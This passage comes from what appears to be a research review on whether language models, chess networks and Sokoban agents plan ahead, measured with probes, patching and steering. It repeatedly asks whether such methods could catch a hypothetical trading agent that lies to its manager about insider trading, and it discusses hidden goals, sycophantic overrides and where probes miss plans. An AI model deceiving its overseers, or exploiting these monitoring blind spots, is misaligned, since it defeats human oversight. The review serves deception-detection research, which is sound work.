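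### Which features carry the look-ahead?

If models store future words for later use, look-ahead probes should rely on pre-cached features. Rofin and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B, using a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features. They deleted each feature at the tokens where it was active, then compared the change in the model's prediction of the next token with the total change in its later predictions. They counted a feature as pre-cached if the ratio of later to immediate change was high.

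The researchers then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions past the next one, and measured how closely each feature aligned with the directions these maps relied on most. This alignment correlated negatively with the ratio at every distance. Features that mattered mainly for later tokens contributed less to look-ahead than features that were directly useful.

Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs and conclude that look-ahead does not come from implicit planning. The breadcrumbs explanation is well supported for this model, though the ratio only approximates how training produced each feature. Whether the result rules out implicit planning depends on what planning is. A model might choose its next word because of a later word it intends to reach, and its representation of that later word would then be directly useful.

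### Ordinary text and text with a fixed destination

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, measured how quickly look-ahead fades in general text. They had three models, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, continue passages from the Pile, then trained linear probes at each layer to predict tokens various distances ahead. A prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than the unigram baseline at any layer of any model.

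They intended this as a control for an experiment on rhyming couplets, in which probes read the activation at the line break after the first line and predicted the rhyming word that would end the second. That word came about eight tokens later on average, yet the probes predicted it correctly far more often than they did the token eight positions ahead in ordinary text. So words eight tokens ahead are not generally decodable from these activations. However, patching showed that most of the models did not use the information at the line break.

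The control is weaker evidence that the information is absent from ordinary text. A linear probe over Gemma's whole vocabulary has 262,208 × 5,376 weights, or about 1.4 billion. Ma and Rui trained each probe on 1,000 passages, which would supply roughly 100,000 examples. With so little data for that many weights, a probe could miss a faint signal. The same kind of probe did succeed on 1,000 couplets, but rhymes draw on a much narrower set of words.

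The kind of text also mattered in a study that did not use probes. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained models about the size of GPT-3 Small on two artificial tasks. They compressed all the prompt's activations, from every layer but the last, into a single code from a limited set, and did the same for the final-layer activation at each token the model generated. Then they computed the *mutual information* between the two codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

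In the first task, the models continued sentences from an artificial grammar, where most constraints are local. The mutual information was highest for the first token written and fell to about a fifth of that ten tokens later. In the second task, the prompt listed the connections of a network in random order, and the model had to write a path from node 1 to node 2, such as "1 11 8 2". The information stayed high along the path. On the shorter paths, the prompt's activations held more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models partly work backwards from the goal, as a person might.

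These measurements cover nearly the whole grid of activations for the prompt, so they show that the model holds information about later steps, but not that any single activation does. The activations can also hold information about a correct path the model doesn't take, which complicates the use of look-ahead as a warning. Each network in the task had two correct paths and a decoy. After the model had written one correct path, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues checked what the prompt's activations held about the other two paths. In models trained in the ordinary way, the activations held 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy when paths were short, and 1.45 times as much when they were longer. If the trading agent's activations work similarly, they could contain both a denial and a confession before it replies, so finding the denial would not show which one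 it will give.

### Reading the next paragraph

Recovering exact words is a demanding test for a plan, because a writer can know what the next paragraph will be about without having chosen its eighth word. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, therefore tried to recover the content of whole paragraphs. They read Llama-3.2-3B's activations at the blank line between paragraphs, which the model treats as one token. They used many or all of the layers at that token, so their method relied on more than one activation.

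One method, the continuation ParaScope, copies the column into a fresh run whose prompt is only a blank line, then lets the model write. The other uses a linear map to turn the column into the input of a separate text decoder. Pochinkov and colleagues scored each result by its similarity to the real next paragraph, with a maximum score of 1. For comparison, they had the model write from a blank line followed by the first few tokens of the real paragraph.

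| What the text was produced from | Similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| A blank line only | 0.20 |
| Continuation ParaScope | 0.43 |
| The first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map and text decoder | 0.55 |
| The full preceding text | 0.82 |

The column therefore provides about as much information as five tokens of the paragraph, and mostly conveys the subject. A language model judge rated 76% of the linear map's paragraphs as at least in a related field, but only 3% as matching the original in moderate detail. The share matching in moderate detail was 15% for the continuation method and 79% for rewriting from the full preceding text. When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to recover an outline of the entire response from the end of the prompt, they recovered little beyond the general subject.

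None of the weaker baselines uses information about the document's topic so far. Neighbouring paragraphs usually share a topic, so a method could score well just by reading the current one. A further experiment with Gemma-2-9B partly addresses this problem by changing the topic abruptly, for example from blockchain to ancient Mayan architecture. Over 20 pairs of topics, the average similarity to the second topic was 0.12 for tokens before the blank line, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 just after it.

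The activation at the blank line contained some information about the new paragraph, but activations in the sentence before it contained almost none. In a related experiment, the prompt named both topics from the start. If these prompts did too, the model could use attention at the blank line to retrieve the second topic, and a snapshot taken one sentence earlier would miss information that was already in the network.

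### Predicting properties of the whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, went further and tried to predict properties of a whole response before the model had written any of it. They trained small nonlinear probes on activations from the prompt in four families of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes had to predict six properties:

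- the length of the response
- the number of steps in a solution
- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer would be correct
- whether it would take the true side on a factual claim

The probes predicted all six better than chance, and they still did better than chance on prompts from a different dataset. Within each model family compared, the probes did better on larger models. They also predicted response length much better than the model did when asked to estimate it. Dong and colleagues call this *emergent response planning*, but leave open whether the activations they read influence the response.

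The last two properties are close to what a deception detector would need, but chance is too weak a baseline for them. Some questions are harder than others, so a probe could predict errors by recognising hard questions, without detecting anything about the model's intentions. Ruling this out would require comparing the probe with a predictor given only the text of the prompt.

Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at later points in the response. The probes' accuracy in predicting the story's animal and whether an answer would be correct began high, dropped in the middle and rose again near the end. They interpret this as an initial outline, then word-by-word writing, then a final stage in which the outcome becomes clear. But they had trained the probes on activations from the prompt, so the dip could also mean that the model still held the information there in a form those probes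 could not read.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested directly whether such a probe finds a plan. They repeated the animal experiment, in which a model reads the first sentence of a story and writes a second that introduces an animal. With Llama-3-8B, one of the models Dong and colleagues had used, they got similar results. Their probe had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first.

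They then took pairs of prompts that led to different animals and copied the activations at the last token of one prompt into the other, at all layers at once. This guaranteed that the response would begin with the other prompt's first token. If the last token also held the choice of animal, the response should have switched to the other prompt's animal too. It did so less than 10% of the time in every model they tested, and in most cases the original animal did not change.

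The model therefore does not rely on the information at that token to pick the animal, though it may store the choice at other tokens of the prompt, which the patch did not change. Hanna and Ameisen also think planning is unlikely here because the choice of animal matters so little to the text. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" enters a garage, but almost any animal could have taken its place, and nothing in the words before "fox" points to a fox in particular.

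### The model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6

Hanna and Ameisen also give an example to show that a future token can be decodable without being planned. Their model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, so when the current token is 4, the token $k$ places later is $4 + 2k$. A probe trained on this model could decode "104" from the activation at "4", fifty tokens in advance and without error. It would beat a word-frequency baseline at any distance.

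A model that counts by twos needs only a rule for adding two. When it reaches 4, its activation holds that number, and a probe can read off 104 because it has learned from its training data which number comes fifty places later. The model doesn't have to represent 104 until it gets there. Natural language is less regular, but a probe can exploit its regularities in the same way, whether or not the model has prepared the later words.

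Hanna and Ameisen therefore use the term "latent planning" only when the representation of a later word both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the words in between to fit it. The counting model meets neither condition. "The capital of Texas is Austin" might meet the first, if the model represents "Austin" at the word "Texas" and would not say it otherwise. It probably fails the second, because "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was called. A better candidate is "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", where the model has to write "an" instead of "a" because the next word is "accountant".

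In the accountant example, the plan is immediately useful because it helps the model choose "an", so Wu and colleagues would call it a breadcrumb. Rofin and colleagues found evidence against a separate store of words saved for later, but this does not rule out plans of this kind. Pre-caching does not show that a model has a plan, since the network that computed sines in advance was only preparing numbers for a sum.

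The same reasoning applies to a detector for the trading agent. A probe that reads the activation at the end of the manager's question might predict that the reply will mention public market data. But the probe may have learned only that prompts with a tip, a rule and a suspicious manager usually lead to that excuse. To show a plan, researchers would have to change the representation that the probe reads, then check that both the excuse and the wording leading up to it change.

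### How far ahead one activation reaches

In ordinary prose, researchers have read only a few tokens ahead from a single activation. Pal and colleagues found information about up to three tokens beyond the next one, mostly where the text was predictable, and Ma and Rui found none at eight using linear probes. Better probes might reach somewhat further. Rhyming verse is the clearest exception, because its form determines in advance what kind of word must end the line. There, one activation can reveal a particular word about eight tokens ahead. The long-range results in path-finding come from readings of the entire prompt, so they can't be attributed to one activation.

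Broad properties of a response can be predicted further ahead than particular words. One activation at the end of a prompt can help predict the length or correctness of a response many sentences long, and the column of activations at a paragraph break indicates the subject of the next paragraph. A snapshot might therefore show that a reply is likely to be false well before the model's activations contain the words of the lie. But accurate prediction alone would not establish whether the model had decided to lie or the prompt was one that usually produces lies.

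## Where in the network is a plan held, and does it move?

Rhyming couplets are useful for studying plans because the first line determines the sound the second must end on, but not the words that lead up to it. A model could write the second line word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it. In 2025, interpretability researchers at Anthropic investigated which of these Claude 3.5 Haiku does. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it responded with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

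The researchers had trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network that stands in for the model's MLPs and expresses what they compute as a few active features from a large dictionary. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this changed more than the last word. The comparison to something starving also disappeared, since it leads naturally to an animal and hardly to a habit.

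*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes a test in which the Anthropic team suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and injected one for "green", at one token of the prompt at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting the feature for a chosen word made the line end on that word 70% of the time. However, the team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The model and the transcoder are private, so nobody outside Anthropic has checked the experiment from end to end.

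If every model worked like this, someone could read one column of the grid at the line break and learn how the line would end, but work on open models has mostly found messier results.

### Two conditions for a plan

The rabbit couplet appears to meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning: the representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word (*forward planning*) and also shapes the words leading up to it (*backward planning*).

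A simple test of planning uses the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". To choose "an" for the right reason, a model must already represent "accountant".

Hanna and Ameisen looked for that representation in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders to split the MLP computations into features, then traced which features increased the activity of others. In Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". They increased the activity of features that promote saying "an", which made that article more likely. Setting the planning features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an". When a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying them by five often corrected it. Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the more common article and a model can choose it by default.

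The planning features seem to influence the article mostly through other features, and not just because the vector for "accountant" resembles the vector for "an". When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all the other features frozen, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly, the effects became much weaker. They also found similar features in a task where the model is less likely to be treating the phrase as a single unit, as it might with "an accountant". In that task, five dogs become one and the model has to write "there is 1".

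The ability grew with model size. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Those with 4 and 8 billion got some of the "an" cases right, and Qwen-3 14B got more than 80% of them. The small models failed even when they could work out the answer. In the task with the dogs, they got the number right but still wrote "there are 1 dog". The middle-sized models also had planning features, but far fewer were active when they chose the wrong article than when they chose the right one.

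### Rhyming without preparing the line

Writing a couplet requires planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen had the same models complete couplets from 985 first lines, and Qwen-3 14B produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed," it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Hanna and Ameisen then traced "laid" back to the features responsible for it.

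The model showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Partway through, features became active that respond to text near the end of a line of verse. These directed attention back to the end of the first line, and attention copied forward the features for the sounds in "stayed". The copied features promoted rhyming words until the model wrote "laid". A snapshot taken at the line break could therefore reveal the sound that the line must end on, but probably not the word, which the model had not yet chosen.

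To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from a different couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these features help control how the couplet ends.

The test for backward planning was less direct. The researchers took the line the model had written under steering and its original line, removed the last word from each, and had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had built the steered line for that rhyme, it should have reached the rhyme more often from that line than from the original. It did about equally well from either. In the larger models, steering had changed the middle of the line by more than ordinary randomness would, but the new words did little to make the new rhyme more likely.

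Some shorter plans did appear. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Boosting features of this kind during simple children's stories sometimes made the larger models write a phrase that led up to the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Even in Qwen-3 14B, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the wording before it.

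### The handoff in Gemma-3-27B

Ma and Rui, whose probes could predict the rhyming word from the line break, compared what a probe can read there with what the model uses, in 14 models from three families. The line break comes straight after the previous line's rhyme word, so information might just accumulate there as the model reads. They therefore measured how much more accurate the probe was at the line break than one token later, at the first word of the new line. In Gemma-3, this gap grew from 0.11 in the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 0.38 in the largest (27 billion). In Qwen3 and Llama-3, they could not distinguish the gap from zero in any model with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but it was clearly positive in the largest model of each family.

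They then used activation patching to look for a *planning site*, a layer and token position where a patch redirects the planned output. One of their prompts ended its first line with "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and its partner ended with "fear". They ran the "fright" prompt, overwrote one activation with its counterpart from the "fear" run, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". In one success, the second line ended with "that someone would appear". They used five such pairs and drew 20 completions per pair for every layer, at both the rhyme word and the line break.

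They also patched all the layers at one position together, so the result does not depend on choosing the right layer. The table gives the share of lines that switched to the new rhyme in four of the models.

| Model | All layers patched at the rhyme word | All layers patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

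Only Gemma-3-27B exceeded 7% at the line break. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could read the upcoming rhyme there, but replacing everything the probe could have read had almost no effect on the rhyme.

Patching one layer at a time shows how Gemma-3-27B differs. A patch affects whatever later layers and later tokens read from the patched position. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the rhyme word worked at every layer, so the second line was still drawing on that position in the late layers. In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the rhyme word worked well in the early layers and then lost most of its effect around layer 30. Over the same stretch, patching the line break began to work, and its effect peaked at layer 33, where 63% of lines switched to the new rhyme. Ma and Rui call this crossover a *handoff*. In the layers before the handoff, patching the line break presumably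 fails because attention has not yet brought the rhyme sound over from the rhyme word, and overwrites the patch when it does.

The peak rate is imprecise because it comes from only five prompt pairs. Its 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The handoff itself seems well supported, though, since it appeared in all five pairs and again when Ma and Rui steered with average differences between rhymes instead of patching. Steering at the line break in layers 30 to 40 switched between 85% and 95% of lines to the new rhyme.

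They next looked for the attention heads that carry the sound from the rhyme word to the line break. Replacing the output of any single head at the line break had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly the line break attended to the rhyme word. Three heads, in layers 28 and 30, put at least 95% of their attention on that word. Replacing the top three together still had almost no effect, but replacing the top five switched 46% of the lines.

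Ma and Rui also ran a stricter test that isolated the route from the rhyme word through these heads. They ran the original prompt with only the rhyme word's activations replaced, saved each head's output at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an unmodified run. Patching the five heads this way switched 57% of the lines, 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Patching random sets of heads or the MLPs switched none. The 90% is a rough figure because there were so few prompt pairs, and its interval extends past 100%. Still, the result illustrates how patching one component at a time can miss the combined effect of several.

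### Other models, other sites

Maar and colleagues used only steering to look for where 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, hold their plans. They averaged a model's activations over 85 lines that ended in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the scaled difference at a single token. After a line about a bird's wing, Gemma2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

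Steering at the rhyme word worked in all 23 models. At the line break, it had a strong effect only in Gemma-3-27B, as Ma and Rui also found, and in the older Gemma-2-9B, which they did not test. Size alone does not determine whether a model uses the line break, since Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are all larger than Gemma-2-9B and do not use it.

The handoff is also only partial. In Gemma3 27B, Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the rhyme word, to the line break, or to both. The model rhymed well when either one was available, but poorly when both were blocked. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads account for most of the effect of steering, and those heads attend to both positions. Maar and colleagues also note that the Anthropic study did not analyse activations at the last word of the first line. Haiku could have a second copy of its plan there.

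They conclude that this sort of planning is universal in models from 1 billion parameters up, which seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. Steering at the first line's rhyme word changes the sound the model tries to rhyme with. A model that looked back at that word only when it had to choose a rhyme would respond the same way, so the result is weak evidence of a plan.

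Their evidence for backward planning is better. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so something in the second line does help predict its ending. But the last few words before the gap could be enough. "Sun and" leads to "rain" even if the model settled on that ending late, and the two heads in Gemma2 9B contributed mostly near the end of the line. That would fit the short plans Hanna and Ameisen found. The two groups may disagree more about how much preparation counts as planning than about what the models do.

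Even when a model stores something early, it seems to be closer to a sound than a word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer the same two Gemma models between "night" and "light", which rhyme. They could shift the probability of a particular word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, less than when they steered from one rhyme sound to another.

In very small models, the line break appears to have no effect on the rhyme. Jacopin looked for the Haiku result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting the feature for a word at the line break of Gemma 2 2B made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change. In case the features were the problem, Jacopin then replaced the entire column at the line break with one from a poem that differed only in its rhyme word. The second line switched to the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples,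 compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be chance. The two columns were measurably different, so the line break did contain information about the rhyme word, but the model made no detectable use of it for the rhyme.

Jacopin's controls also show how steering can mislead. Randomly chosen features tended to have their strongest effect at the last token of the prompt, just as the rhyme features did, though the effect was far smaller. Steering at the last token has the most direct path to the next word. A peak in a steering experiment may therefore mark where steering most affects the output, whether or not the model holds a plan there. Jacopin does not think the result refutes the Anthropic study, since Haiku is an estimated 100 to 1,000 times larger than these models.

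### Telling planning from improvising

A correct rhyme does not show how the model found it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." "Habit" is one of the two rhymes that Haiku had considered. They then tested whether Gemma had planned it.

The test for planning has two parts. First, a feature must promote a particular later word while the model is still choosing an earlier one. Second, suppressing the feature at that earlier point must change the next word, change at least one of the words in between and remove the later word from the output. A feature that promotes a later word but matters only just before the model writes it counts as improvisation.

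In Gemma-2-2B, no feature in the carrot couplet passed both parts of the test. Features promoting "habit" became important only at the final word, where a group representing sounds seems to have combined with one representing compulsion, as in "had to grab". Haiku apparently had the word ready at the line break, while Gemma-2-2B selected it only at the end of the line.

Nainani and colleagues then applied the test to 60 short programming problems that the model could solve. They classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, but could not classify the other 36. Some cases were ambiguous because the later word was already in the prompt, so the feature might only have been tracking its appearance there. In others, suppressing the feature made the output nonsense, which does not show that the model had lost a plan.

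A single model can have different planning sites for different tasks. In one problem, the model used a formula containing $(n+2)$, and the earliest feature promoting the "2" was in the lowest layer, at the word "find" in the instructions. Suppressing that feature made the model switch to a different method that gave wrong answers. In another problem, a feature promoting "sort" appeared at layer 17, on the token just before the first line of code.

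The "find" case is the less convincing of the two, because it is hard to see how the lowest layer could have computed at that word that the solution would need a 2. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features passed both parts of the test even though only one of the ten words each promoted most was related to the task. Suppressing such a feature could disrupt the program for some other reason.

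The model's base version, without instruction tuning, solved only 7 of the 13 planned problems. On the formula problem, it had features promoting two incompatible continuations at once, much as Haiku held both "rabbit" and "habit" as candidates, and it followed the wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the features for that continuation, the model wrote the correct formula.

### Choosing where to read

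A probe at the line break of Llama-3.1-70B could still serve as an alarm, even if it detects only a by-product. But the line break would be the wrong place to intervene, because editing the copy of the plan there leaves the rhyme unchanged. It might also be an unstable place to monitor, because further training could remove that copy without making the model's rhymes worse.

The trading agent might base its denial on the earlier message containing the tip, just as Llama bases its rhyme on the first line. If so, a probe at the end of the manager's question would read a position that plays no part in producing the lie.

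The right layer is as hard to guess as the right token. In Gemma-3-27B, control of the ending moves from the rhyme word at layer 10 to the line break at layer 40. In Qwen3-32B, it stays with the rhyme word throughout. A location that works in one model may be useless in a larger model from the same family, as Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B show, so researchers would have to search again for each model and probably for each kind of task. They can do this for couplets because they know what the alternative outcome looks like and can score it with a pronouncing dictionary. For a deception that nobody has anticipated, they would know neither what the alternative looks like nor how to score it.

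Some plans may not be held in a single place. Maar and colleagues also steered the answers to simple questions, for example from "an elephant" to "a whale". Steering changed the article as well as the noun in all 23 models. But when the question pointed strongly to one answer, steering at the best single layer and token gave only partial control. They suggest that the model spreads its planned answer over several positions and layers. They infer this from incomplete steering, which a crude steering vector could also explain. If they are right, a snapshot would be least adequate when the context most strongly favors one answer.

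### From a rhyme to a lie

The couplets show that a language model can represent a later word, and use it to shape earlier ones, without this appearing in the text. The evidence is strongest for Haiku and for very short phrases in the open models. This finding makes it harder to argue that a system trained to predict the next word could never work towards a concealed end, but it doesn't show that models do so when they deceive.

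A planned rhyme is unusually easy to find. The prompt calls for one, the end of the first line determines its sound, and it appears soon afterwards at a predictable place. The trading agent's excuse could take many forms and might have to stay consistent over several replies. The agent may also settle on it only after the manager asks a question. Without an equivalent of the line break, a researcher would have no obvious place to look for the excuse.

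The mechanisms also seem specific to their tasks. Hanna and Ameisen found one circuit for articles and a different one for couplets, and they expect models to acquire planning piecemeal, starting where it most improves their predictions. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhymes in Gemma2 9B contribute little when it answers questions. Where a model holds a rhyme is therefore a poor guide to where it would hold a lie, and not finding long plans in verse is only weak evidence that a model doesn't make them for other tasks.

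The negative results also don't set a limit for current systems. The open models in these studies have at most 70 billion parameters and are much less capable than the strongest models now in use. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why the training method might matter. In ordinary pre-training, a model that chooses the wrong article is immediately given the right one from the training text, so it never has to continue from its mistake. In reinforcement learning it has to continue from its own words, which may favor planning more, though nobody has tested this on couplets.

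Hanna and Ameisen mention a further difficulty with hidden goals, which may never produce a single revealing word. Their method starts from such a word, like "laid" or "an", and works backwards to its causes. For a goal that shows only in the overall tendency of a model's advice, they propose starting from a direction in activation space that represents a broader action, such as refusing or making a particular suggestion. Someone would first have to find that direction and show that it causally affects what the model does.

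## What do networks that play chess and puzzles show about plans several moves long?

A plan to deceive would probably have several steps that depend on one another, unlike a planned rhyme, which is a single word. Researchers studying language models rarely know what those steps should be. Games are easier to study because a chess puzzle has a known best line of play, which researchers can compare with what they read from a network's internal state.

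### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) began this line of work with *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a study of Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a search program that tries out moves. Jenner and colleagues removed the search and kept only the network that proposes moves, so any look-ahead had to happen within a single run of the network. The network is a 15-layer transformer with one token position for each of the 64 squares, and attention can go from any square to any other.

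The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting both sides' moves.

For activation patching, they altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker version's. Then they copied activations from the altered run into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the square where the first move lands mattered most in the late layers. In between, the landing square of the *third* move (h4 in the example) became important. Patching it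 at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

One attention head in layer 12 carries much of this information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight that links those two squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million weights in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the movement of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook, and seem to help compute what the piece could do from its new square.

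Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. For each square $y$, it computes

$$\mathrm{score}(y) = (U h_y)^\top (V h_{t_1})$$

where $h_y$ is the activation at that square, $h_{t_1}$ is the activation at the first move's landing square, and $U$ and $V$ are tables of learned weights. The square with the highest score is the prediction. At its best layer the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

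The probe reaches 92% by comparing all 64 squares at one layer, which is a row of the grid, and it needs as input the square where the first move lands. The figure therefore does not mean that one activation contains the third move. It also applies only to puzzles that Leela solves. Jenner and colleagues left out the others because a network that chooses the wrong move may be following another line, and they would not have known which line to look for.

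### Longer lines, rival lines and forgotten ones

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle, though the size of the effect varied greatly with the pattern of squares involved. The seventh move seems to be near the limit, because a probe could predict its landing square only slightly better than a probe on a random network.

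Cruz also selected about 600 puzzles in which Leela split its probability between two first moves, each starting a different line of play. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. The network therefore seems to represent both lines before choosing one, much as the path-finding models held information about a correct path they did not take. Cruz adds that these experiments cannot show whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

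The network can even favour the correct move in an intermediate layer and then output a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used a *logit lens*, which applies a network's final output step to an earlier layer to show which move that layer favours. They collected 8,648 puzzles where this happened. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. A probe for the third move reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and cutting the attention link in layer 12 still made the correct move less likely.

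The late layers shifted toward safe play. About 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the activations at layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The same steering made it fail some puzzles it had solved before. Exactly how the late layers override the solution remains unknown.

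A probe on the middle layers could thus correctly detect a sacrifice and still mispredict the move. A probe on the trading agent might likewise find a fully prepared denial that later layers replace with a confession. Whether the agent intended to deceive would then depend partly on how we define intention, but anyone using the probe to predict the agent's reply would get a false alarm. Sandmann and colleagues point to related findings in language models, where late layers can override a correct answer with one that agrees with the user.

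### A plan laid out over a board

Leela's network chooses a move in one run, so its plans have little time to develop. Networks that play Sokoban have more time. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The networks are DRCs, a type that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. They are recurrent, so they carry a memory from one move to the next. The most studied version has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Each run is called a *tick*. Each layer's memory is laid out like the board, with its own set of numbers for every square. The networks learn only from rewards, without a built-in model of what each move would do.

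Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a linear probe to predict which way, if at all, the network would later push a box off a given square. The probe reads 32 numbers at that square and has five possible outputs (up, down, left, right or never). Across the whole board, these outputs form chains of arrows that lead from boxes to targets. Letting the probe read the neighbouring squares as well hardly improved it, so each step of the plan is stored at the square it concerns, and a single square reveals only one step of the route.

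These plans extend much further ahead than any in the chess results. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used a similar probe and predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They excluded the first five steps of each puzzle, however, because the plan was still forming then.

A follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), showed that researchers can read the plan without a probe. The network's memory consists of 96 *channels*, each a map with one number per square. In some channels, a high number means that a box will move right from that square, and others represent the other directions in the same way. The paper classified 59 channels as holding parts of the plan. Erasing the information these channels carried over from the previous step lowered the share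 of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover later steps. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network keeps the second push in a long-term channel until the first is over. Reading only the short-term channels at that square would miss the second push.

### How the plan changes from tick to tick

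The network builds its plan from both ends, with its weights extending the routes a little further at each tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. Walls produce negative numbers, and the same weights carry these back along a route to erase a dead end. Where two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left. In a level with two equally good routes, both were visible after the first tick, and the network settled on one during its second step.

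In one of Bush and colleagues' puzzles, the readings change completely. After the first tick, the arrows lead the upper-left box down through a corridor to the central target. This short route cannot work because the box would block the corridor, and the player could not get to its left side to push it right towards the target. The player would also lose access to another box and its target. Over the following ticks, a longer route that avoids the corridor replaces the short one. The sixth and last reading comes at the end of the second step. Someone who stopped after the first reading would have named a route that the network soon replaced.

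As far as the probe could tell, the working plan did not exist yet at the first reading, so the choice of square or layer was not why the reading failed. The network has no randomness between the ticks of a step, so its state at one tick determines its state at the next, unlike the trading agent with a 60% chance of lying, where a random draw decides the outcome. But the network still has to compute that next state, and the only sure way to learn the result earlier is to run a copy ahead.

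Extra time improves the network's plan. When Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over the 15 additional ticks. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%, largely because the network no longer pushed its first box too soon. More than 16 extra steps lowered the success rate slightly.

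The trained network also gains planning time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle early in a puzzle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. At the start of these circles, its plan matched its later moves less well than at comparable moments (F1 scores of 0.51 versus 0.68), and the plan then improved faster than usual. Forcing the network to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles.

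### Changing the plan changes the moves

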